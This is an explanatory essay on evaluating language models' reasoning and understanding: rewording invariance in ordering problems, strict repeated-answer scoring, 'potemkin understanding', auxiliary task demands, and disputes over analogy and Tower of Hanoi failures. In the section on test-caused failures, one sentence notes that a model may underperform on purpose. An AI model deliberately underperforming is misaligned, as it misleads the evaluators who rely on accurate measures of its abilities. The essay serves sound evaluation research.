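A pair with one right answer counts as half correct in the mean accuracy. Invariance is how often the model gives the same answer to both versions.

GPT-5-mini got both versions right in 54.6% of pairs (*R*), both wrong in 12.6% (*D*), and only one right in 32.9% (*U*). Its mean accuracy was therefore 54.6 + 32.9/2, or about 71%. A model that got both versions right in 71% of pairs and both wrong in the rest would have the same mean accuracy, even though rewording a problem would never change whether it answered correctly.

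Comparing its accuracy on the two wordings would not have revealed this, because the scores were similar, at 70.0% and 72.0%. Rewording made 278 right answers wrong and 314 wrong answers right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. With those two scores, *R* could have been anywhere from 42% to 70%. If the two answers had been statistically independent, *R* would have been about 50%, not far below the actual figure.

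High invariance is not enough either, because a model that always answers yes has 100% invariance but only 50% accuracy. Jiang and Zhai correct for this by calculating how often two independent answers would agree given the model's tendency to answer yes. If it answers yes with probability *q*, the expected agreement is *q*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, which is 82% for a model that answers yes nine times in ten. After this correction, the answers of the smallest model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed no more often on average than expected by chance.

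Much of the instability is also unrelated to wording, because these models generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the original prompt twice, 24.9% of its answers changed, compared with 33% after rewording. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 3.6% and 12.1%, so a much larger share of its instability appears to come from the wording.

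### Results on the ordering problems

Jiang and Zhai tested six models on lines of 4 to 1,024 people, doubling the length each time, with 200 pairs of problems at each length. None of the models wrote out any reasoning before answering. The table shows percentages averaged over all lengths.

| Model | Original wording right | Rewording right | Both right (*R*) | Same answer to both wordings | Same answer when the original is repeated |
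|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

The two strongest models were at least 94% accurate on the original wording for lines of up to 128 people. At 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 still got 77.5% of the problems right in the original wording, but it got both wordings right in only 56.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The weaker models declined on much shorter lines, and GPT-5-mini fell from 94.0% at four people to 75.5% at eight.

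Reordering the sentences alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Turning every sentence around as well lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. The models therefore struggled mostly with sentences like "Bob is behind Amy", rather than with the order of the facts.

#### Other words for the same order

Jiang and Zhai also rewrote the same problems with "left of" and "right of". GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% on the original wording to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the reworded problems, although yes was correct for only half of them. Which model appears better at ordering therefore depends on which pair of words is tested.

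Qwen3.5-27B got 87.1% right when the problems said that one person was "more zorbic" or "less zorbic" than another. With the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", accuracy on the reworded problems was only 54.6%, even though the prompt explained that the two were opposites. One possible reason is that "more" and "less" already indicate how to turn a sentence around, so the models may have relied on familiar patterns instead of working out the relation from the stated rule.

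Jiang and Zhai also used this method to test eight models on "if–then" rules about made-up words. One version of each rule put the conditions first, after "if", and the other put them last, after "whenever". Average accuracy on the two versions differed by less than two points for every model, yet each model got exactly one version right in 18.0% to 31.6% of pairs. The researchers did not repeat identical prompts in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of this disagreement came from the wording.

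#### More reasoning, and the drop at 2,048

GPT-5.4, a later model, can reason before answering, and users can set how much it reasons. With reasoning turned off, it solved 77.1% of the original ordering problems and 82.6% of the reworded ones, averaged over lengths up to 1,024. The scores rose to 97.7% and 96.9% at low reasoning effort, and to 99.9% and 99.4% at high effort.

At 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 on high effort still got 94.0% of the original problems right, but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. It had not run out of space to reason. However, the generator reworded problems differently at this length. It turned around sentences at random along the whole line, whereas on shorter lines it had turned around a block of facts about one end.

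Spreading out the changes seems to make the problems harder. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 74.9% on shorter lines when the changes were spread out, compared with 82.6% when they were not. As Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, the drop at 2,048 people therefore cannot be attributed to length alone. Testing high effort on 1,024-person lines with spread-out changes would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of spreading out the changes.

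Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the ordering results are a better illustration of the method than of what current models can do.

### What passing or failing would show

The ordering problems have their own shortcut. The question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, so a model can answer it from a single sentence. If Amy is at one end and any sentence puts her in front of someone, she must be at the front of the line. Jiang and Zhai point this out and accept that the test does not isolate multi-step reasoning. A longer line gives the model more text to search but does not require it to link more facts. Asking about two people in the middle would remove this shortcut.

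An earlier version of the generator contained another shortcut because it listed the names in the order people stood. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on those problems got at least 99% right at every length. With the names shuffled, its accuracy fell to 62.3% on the original wording and 66.1% on the rewording. Rewording helped Jiang and Zhai notice the problem before they knew its cause. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no such training, also did worse with shuffled names, scoring 77.3% compared with 90.5% when the names were in order.

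Passing is therefore evidence only about the problem sizes and wordings tested. Failing shows that the model did not apply the rule reliably, but doesn't show why. It may have missed the relevant sentence, misread "behind", reasoned badly or made a random slip.

If competence is what a system could do under suitable conditions, a competent system doesn't have to get every version right. Few people could read 1,023 scrambled sentences and answer without notes, and even with notes they would sometimes make mistakes, but nobody would conclude that they don't understand what "in front of" means. Requiring every version to be right makes more sense as a standard of reliability.

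Wu and colleagues suggested that people can adapt to unfamiliar rules but may need more time to do so accurately. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern on problems with up to 1,024 people, where most of its errors disappeared when it could reason. Its failures without reasoning are therefore weak evidence that it lacked the rule.

Direct evidence about people's consistency is limited. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people everyday reasoning problems and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. One problem asks where Chicago is relative to Ali, who was facing it and has turned right. People's first and second answers were only moderately consistent. When *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) paraphrased questions about values, people's answers matched about 85% of the time, while those of eight of nine language models matched every time. Questions about values don't test reasoning,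 but the comparison shows that perfect consistency is not normal for people.

The size and pattern of a model's errors seem more informative about its competence than whether it makes any. If a model makes errors equally often on every wording, it may have the rule but apply it unreliably. If it fails much more often on one wording than on an equally difficult one, its method probably depends on the wording.

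### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues applied a similarly strict standard to questions that most people find easy. Their exam, published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that test the same skill, often with a new picture and a different answer. In one question, the model has to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

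Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. A stricter score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The stricter score magnifies small differences. If a model gets one question right on five of its six tries, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and only five avoid the mistake. So a single error among a family's 24 answers cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

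However, the top models' errors were concentrated on particular questions rather than spread at random. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time, and the top models did much better than that. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so it almost always got a given question either right every time or wrong every time.

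Kelly and colleagues argue that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This is a lenient standard, since one right answer in 16 is enough. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 answers to that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 answers to the other three questions. Human checkers had found the variant clear and faithful to the original task, but it was evidently harder for the models, which may have lacked some part of the ability that only this variant required.

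Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following questions, even by the stricter measure. The newest models therefore nearly meet a strict standard of consistency on simple text problems, at least for families of four.

#### Choosing questions that models get wrong

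Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They selected the variants in a similar way, with two more models. This method finds weak spots efficiently, but the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A random sample of everyday questions would probably include many more that every model gets right.

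Selection can also favour some models over others, because it targets the weaknesses of the models used to choose the questions. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without using models. The problem is smaller here because 16 of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting questions, although newer models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same companies.

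Questions that models get wrong are more likely to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. After 251 question families passed their test of human difficulty, Kelly and colleagues checked them for these faults and for variants that changed the task, and dropped 115.

The comparison with people has the opposite bias. Four people answered each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three got right, which raised average human accuracy from 80.3% on the candidate questions to 90.8% on the final ones. Nobody tested whether the same person could answer all four questions in a family, or repeat the right answers. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each question would get all four right 68% of the time and 16 in a row right 21% of the time. Real mistakes may be less evenly spread, so people's actual scores could be higher, but there is no evidence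 that people would beat the 85.8% average of the top five models.

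## Testing whether a model can use a concept it can define

The ordering problems and Humanity's First Exam test a model repeatedly on the same kind of task, while other probes test one concept through different tasks. For example, a tester might ask a model to define a haiku, then to recognise one, write one and complete one with a missing line. A model that can define a haiku may still fail the other tasks, whereas teachers expect a student who can define one to manage the rest, so they seldom check them all. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 could explain how to compare decimal numbers, yet it answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

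### Why a short exam can work for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a few questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the middle line is enough to reveal the mistake.

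Their formal version starts from all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives a string 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f*<sup>∗</sup>. The set *F<sub>h</sub>* contains every interpretation that a person might have, and *F<sub>l</sub>* contains every interpretation that a language model might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings that meets this condition:

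if *f* is in *F<sub>h</sub>* and *f*(*x*) = *f*<sup>∗</sup>(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*<sup>∗</sup>.

A person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one question in the keystone set wrong. The table shows whether each of three strings counts as a haiku under three interpretations of the word.

| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
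|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person's mistake: the middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A model's mistake: the definition is right, but any three-line poem will do | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose people make only the eight-syllable mistake. The definition alone is then a keystone set, because anyone who makes that mistake rejects the definition. The model in the last row accepts the definition and so passes, but it also accepts the 5-8-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. A model has it when it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but still misinterprets the concept.

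### When the same exam works for models

The paper's main formal result is that a keystone set is a valid test for models if *F<sub>l</sub>* = *F<sub>h</sub>*. This follows because the condition above then covers models as well as people. The test is also valid when the two sets differ, as long as no mistaken interpretation in *F<sub>l</sub>* agrees with *f*<sup>∗</sup> on every string in *S*, because any model that passes must then have the correct interpretation.

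For example, suppose the only mistake models make is to give the middle line nine syllables, which no person believes is correct. Models' misunderstandings then differ from people's, but the definition still works as a test because a model with this mistake would reject it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in their abstract that human benchmarks are valid for models *only* if models' misunderstandings mirror those of people. A benchmark can still be valid when models make mistakes that people don't, as long as those mistakes cause the models to fail it.

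A keystone set becomes invalid if any model passes it with a mistaken interpretation. The paper correctly states this as a corollary, but it applies only to that particular set of questions. In the haiku example, a tester who replaces the definition with the 5-8-5 poem catches both mistakes.

The paper also defines *F<sub>l</sub>* very broadly, as the interpretations of any possible language model. These could include mistakes as contrived as Kripke's "quus", so a tester can only aim to exclude the mistakes that actual models are likely to make, and identifying those requires experiments.

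### Definitions compared with use

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each of 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, and 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). The researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

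After defining a concept correctly, a model had to use it in three tasks. In classification, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and the bias examples were Reddit posts labelled by psychologists. In generation, the model wrote its own example under extra constraints, such as including the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example so that the concept did or didn't apply, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

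The failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to use it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

#### What the scaled rate means

A model that guessed would get about half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers so that a rate of 1 would mean chance performance. The models got about 28% of these questions wrong. The researchers did not double the rates for generation and editing, because guessing would seldom produce a correct haiku.

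Critics have complained that the scaling makes the failures look worse than they are. The scaling does make sense if a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, because the doubled rate is then the share of questions on which it guesses. But a reader who mistakes 0.55 for the share of wrong answers will conclude that classification caused the most errors, when it caused the fewest.

The next table gives the unscaled percentage of wrong answers in each domain, as a simple average over the seven models.

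| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The models did best at classifying game theory examples and worst at generating them, while the order was reversed for psychological biases. A general inability to apply concepts would not explain this reversal, so the particular tasks probably mattered a great deal.

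#### Is a definition enough?

One objection is that a single definition is not enough to serve as a keystone set, even for people. Students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, and such a student could interpret the concept in the same way as the model in the haiku table. If so, a model that defines a concept correctly and then fails to use it has not shown a kind of misunderstanding that people don't have. Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times.

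They replied with a simulation that added correctly answered classification questions to the definition. A model counted as understanding the concept if it then got 10 more questions right. Adding these questions to the keystone set improved the results only modestly.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because 10 right answers in a row is a strict standard. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only 35% of the time. If that chance were the same for every concept, longer keystone sets would not raise the 35% figure. The simulation therefore can't distinguish a mistaken interpretation from occasional slips. The benchmark also had only about ten classification examples per concept, too few to leave 10 fresh questions after some were added to the keystone set.

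#### Is the task too hard?

Other failures may come from the task format. A model could write a good analogy but break a rule about pronouns, and the published rates don't separate such mistakes from misuse of the concept. The game theory constraints were especially demanding. One prompt asked for a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

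At least one constraint seems impossible to meet. It required every payoff in a symmetric game to be different, even between the two players. But in a symmetric game, each player's payoffs are the other's with the roles swapped, so every number must appear at least twice. This affects at most one of the nine game theory concepts and can't explain the overall result, though it shows why a failed generation task is hard to interpret.

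Mancoridis and colleagues responded to the concern about difficulty with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. They chose those examples to illustrate the point, and they did not give the same tasks to people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct definitions were a poor guide to what these models could do, but much weaker evidence that people would have done better on the same tasks.

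### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a mistaken but stable interpretation, or it might apply the concept differently from one task to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each instance to the model that had written it and asked whether the concept applied.

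They called the rate of disagreement "incoherence" and again doubled it, so that a score of 1 corresponds to chance. The average was 0.22, so the models gave inconsistent answers about 11% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The formal framework fits models near the top of that range poorly, because it assumes that each model has a single interpretation *f*.

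Ananya describes an earlier, related study from 2024 in which GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about AI-generated text or images.

Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automated procedure that needs no list of concepts. It starts with a benchmark question that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions and answers them, then writes a second version of each answer that contains a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers, and each unexpected grade counts as a failure. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then disagreed with its own answer.

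On average, about 31% of the grades disagreed with the answers, which doubles to a failure rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. They argue that any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grade. But a disagreement could also come from an ambiguous question, an arithmetic slip or a "subtle error" that left the answer correct. The figure is a lower bound only if all these cases count as misunderstanding the concept.

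The two procedures also ranked the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest incoherence, but two of the three lowest failure rates when grading their own answers. In contrast, o3-mini almost never rejected its own examples but had a failure rate of 0.66 when grading its own answers. The two procedures are therefore probably not both good measures of one general defect in understanding.

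### Results from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on models released in 2026. The closest study is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models for self-consistency on 491 concepts. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and most were newer than those in the 2025 study.

Two of their 12 tests resemble the earlier one. The model wrote a valid or an invalid example of a concept and then judged it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average agreement was 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones. Subtracting these scores from 1 gives incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as in 2025.

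Models may have improved despite that match, since the two studies used different concepts, prompts and models. The set-up seems to matter a lot. GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score in 2025, but in the newer study it reached almost perfect agreement on several similar tests. Some disagreement is also random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 trials five times each, on average 92.3% of a trial's results matched its most common result.

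Models may do better on valid examples than on invalid ones partly because they tend to say yes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Newer models can also be too quick to say no. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, showed five models definitions from an international standard, along with versions falsified by deleting a phrase or swapping words. Most of the models, including GPT-5.2, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, and often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. A test with only false definitions would have made most of these models look much more knowledgeable than they were.

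#### Consistent mistakes

Even perfect self-consistency would not show that a model understands a concept. A model that believed haiku had a 5-8-5 pattern could write 5-8-5 poems and approve every one. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) formally defines a model as consistent if the answers it might generate are exactly those it believes to be valid, even if those beliefs are wrong.

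Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified, after allowing for the models' scores on a medical benchmark. They call this the "consistency dilemma". The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from comparing ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it, and leaving out one of the 12 tests substantially weakened the overall relationship.

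#### Missing knowledge or failure to apply it

A model that can explain a concept may fail to apply it for several reasons. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss this gap for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. A model may lack the capacity, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the relevant beliefs without using them to choose an action. Similarly, a person can know the rules of chess and still struggle to play out a few moves in their head.

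*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures the gap as accuracy on questions about what a character thinks or feels minus accuracy on questions that use this to predict or evaluate behaviour. Both accuracies have to be reported with the gap, because a gap of zero can mean that a model does equally well or equally badly on both kinds of question. The applied questions also require common sense and knowledge of causes, so a gap may reflect a lack of these rather than a failure to use the concept.

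*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, gives models the knowledge they need to answer its questions. The questions at each level require the same knowledge, but applying it gets harder from one level to the next. With the knowledge supplied, seven of eight models scored at least 83.3% at the middle level, but scores at the highest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements that explain how to apply the knowledge raised the highest-level scores by 2.9 to 15.3 points. These statements may give away part of the answer, but errors made by models that have been given the knowledge are still better evidence of a problem with applying it than a correct definition followed by a failed task.

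## Failures caused by the test rather than by a missing ability

People also fail to use knowledge they have. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, though they know it was Noah's ark. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that an isolated failure seldom shows that a mental capacity is missing. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure does show this "auxiliary oversight", and they describe three things that can make a competent language model fail.

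The most familiar way a test causes failures is by imposing an auxiliary demand, which lowers performance but is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Suppose an addition test requires answers in Roman numerals, and a model's accuracy falls. Roman numerals are an auxiliary demand because a person can add without knowing them. Longer numbers may also lower accuracy, but their length is not an auxiliary demand because carrying across many columns is part of addition.

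A model may also fail because it has too little computation available when it answers. GPT-5.4's errors on the ordering problems mostly disappeared once it could reason first. Millière and Rathkopf give a purer example, in which a model can repeat an internal processing step without writing anything down. The model was asked what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks".

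Finally, one mechanism in a network can interfere with another, as memorised answers did in the small networks that had learned clock-face addition. This is the hardest of the three to detect from outside, because the tester may be unable to switch off the interfering mechanism by rewording the question. A model may also underperform on purpose.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a tester can check which of two sentences the model gives a higher probability without asking it a question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 models both ways. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

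Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the direct test, a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the other, a prompt asked the model which sentence was more grammatically correct and told it to answer 1 or 2. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered 1 would score 50%. Models generally scored higher on the direct test, and some scored barely above chance when asked.

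Hu and Frank predicted that this gap would be wider for less capable models, which have fewer resources for handling the question itself. They measured the gap as a difference in log odds, ln[accuracy/(1 − accuracy)]. A model that scores 80% on the direct test and 50% when asked has a gap of 1.39, and one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, but for grammar the statistical evidence was modest (*p* = 0.046), and in two of the five model families the gap hardly changed.

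Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object that the probability test applies a double standard, because people can judge a sentence by itself, whereas the models got pairs that differed in one small detail. Leivada and colleagues looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate Hu and Frank's grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly.

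This low figure probably has more to do with probability than with grammar. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words is less likely to occur than a short ungrammatical one made of common words, and a good model of text should give it a lower probability. Researchers can adjust for such factors. Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which adjusted probabilities for single sentences correlated at 0.72 to 0.79 with people's ratings of how acceptable the sentences were. Leivada and colleagues have a stronger argument when they deny that the pair test shows human-like judgement. The test shows that a model is sensitive to grammar, but several of these models could not report on grammar when asked.

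#### Where a character will look

Reading a model's probabilities does not remove every auxiliary factor. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used this method for the false-belief test, a standard test of theory of mind. In the test, a character puts an object somewhere, and another character moves it. The first character should look in the old place if they missed the move and in the new place if they saw it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues made 192 versions of 12 such stories and compared the probabilities that 17 models assigned to the two places.

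Half the versions ended with a phrase like "thinks the book is in the", and half with one like "goes to get the book from the". The table shows what percentage of the time four OLMo 2 base models chose the old place, calculated from their published accuracies.

| Parameters | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
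| 1 billion | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

A model that keeps track of what the character knows should choose the old place far more often when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. On the "goes to get" stories, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always named the object's real location, even when the character had missed the move. On the "thinks" stories, it distinguished the two cases to some extent. The 13-billion-parameter model chose the old place in 94% of the stories where the character had missed the move, but this is weak evidence that it tracks what the character knows, because it also chose the old place in 81% of the stories where the character had watched the move.

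Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" steers a model towards the old place because people often use it when a belief is wrong or doubtful. Human answers show a similar effect. The wording can therefore hide an ability or make a model appear to have one, and a tester needs both kinds of story and both wordings to tell which is happening. The smallest model hardly distinguished the two kinds of story under either wording, as one would expect if it lacked the ability.

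### Giving people and models the same preparation

Comparing models with people adds another complication, because what looks like the same task may place different demands on each. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", which stands between two plural nouns. The models made almost no errors on that verb when "near the cabinets" was left out, but did worse than chance when it was included. People in an earlier study had stayed above chance on similar Italian sentences.

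The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got each sentence with no preparation. Andrew Lampinen therefore gave two versions of a later model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences first. According to Lappin, with two examples the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version beat them on almost every structure. Both improved further with eight examples. Even the two-example prompt contained less information than the people's instructions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them.

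The examples seem unlikely to have taught the models the whole skill, since a model could hardly learn nested agreement from two sentences unless it already had most of the ability. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of preparation, but the same models did improve when given eight examples instead of two.

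People do not always outperform models when both are given the same task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports results for both on seven kinds of difficult sentence. People's average accuracy was at most 41.7% on each kind, and the models did better overall, although they also struggled.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

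In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*.

Critics suspected that the model had seen many similar problems in training. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, rewrote the problems with a scrambled alphabet printed in the prompt. In an alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j*, if *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*, then *f z t n* should change to *f z t j*. Some problems also required the solver to skip a letter. Lewis and Mitchell found that the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply, while people did about as well as before. They concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's.

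Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems require the solver to find positions in an unfamiliar list, which involves counting, a known weakness of language models. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code only to look up letters' positions, without being told to, and did about as well as the roughly 100 people who tried each set of problems, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Of the wrong answers from GPT-4 with code, 46% followed a valid but simpler rule, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

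GPT-4's improvement when it could use code is good evidence that the original failures exaggerated its weakness at analogies, but it does not show that difficulty with counting caused them. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length first. The extra reasoning could therefore explain the improvement. Testing a version that reasoned at length without code would help separate the two explanations.

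Looking up letters' positions also changes the problem. In the scrambled alphabet, *x y l k* becomes 1 2 3 4 and *x y l w* becomes 1 2 3 5, a familiar kind of number sequence. Success on that sequence shows that the model can draw the analogy, but it is weaker evidence that the model can do so in an unfamiliar order, which is what the critics doubted. Webb and colleagues could fairly answer that turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a sensible way to solve it.

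The original drop has almost disappeared for the strongest models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models 1,200 of these problems each. GPT-5.4 got 99.2% right with adjacent letters and 97.3% with skipped ones, where people had averaged 51.5% in the earlier study. Three other models beat that human figure, but GLM-5.3 scored only 29.5%. Long and colleagues do not say whether the models could run code, so these results cannot establish what caused GPT-4's failures.

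On the problems with skipped letters, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right when it had to repair a sequence containing one wrong letter, but it averaged about 75% on the other five types. A general difficulty in counting does not explain this gap well. The model's errors on the repairs look more like it consistently applied a wrong rule.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A similar dispute concerned long puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models from early 2025 four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten, and the models had to list every move.

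The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to around zero on larger ones. Near the point of collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

Alex Lawsen soon published *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that he wrote with an AI model and later described as a joke. It nevertheless made three points that others took seriously:

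- The longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of characters share a small boat, had no solution, so the models could only fail.
- Several models succeeded when asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves.

The output limit matters only for the largest puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) leaves fewer than two tokens per move. But the models were already failing at ten disks, where the full list of 1,023 moves needs only about 10,000 tokens if each move takes about ten. Occasional mistakes explain those failures better. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves without error only 36% of the time.

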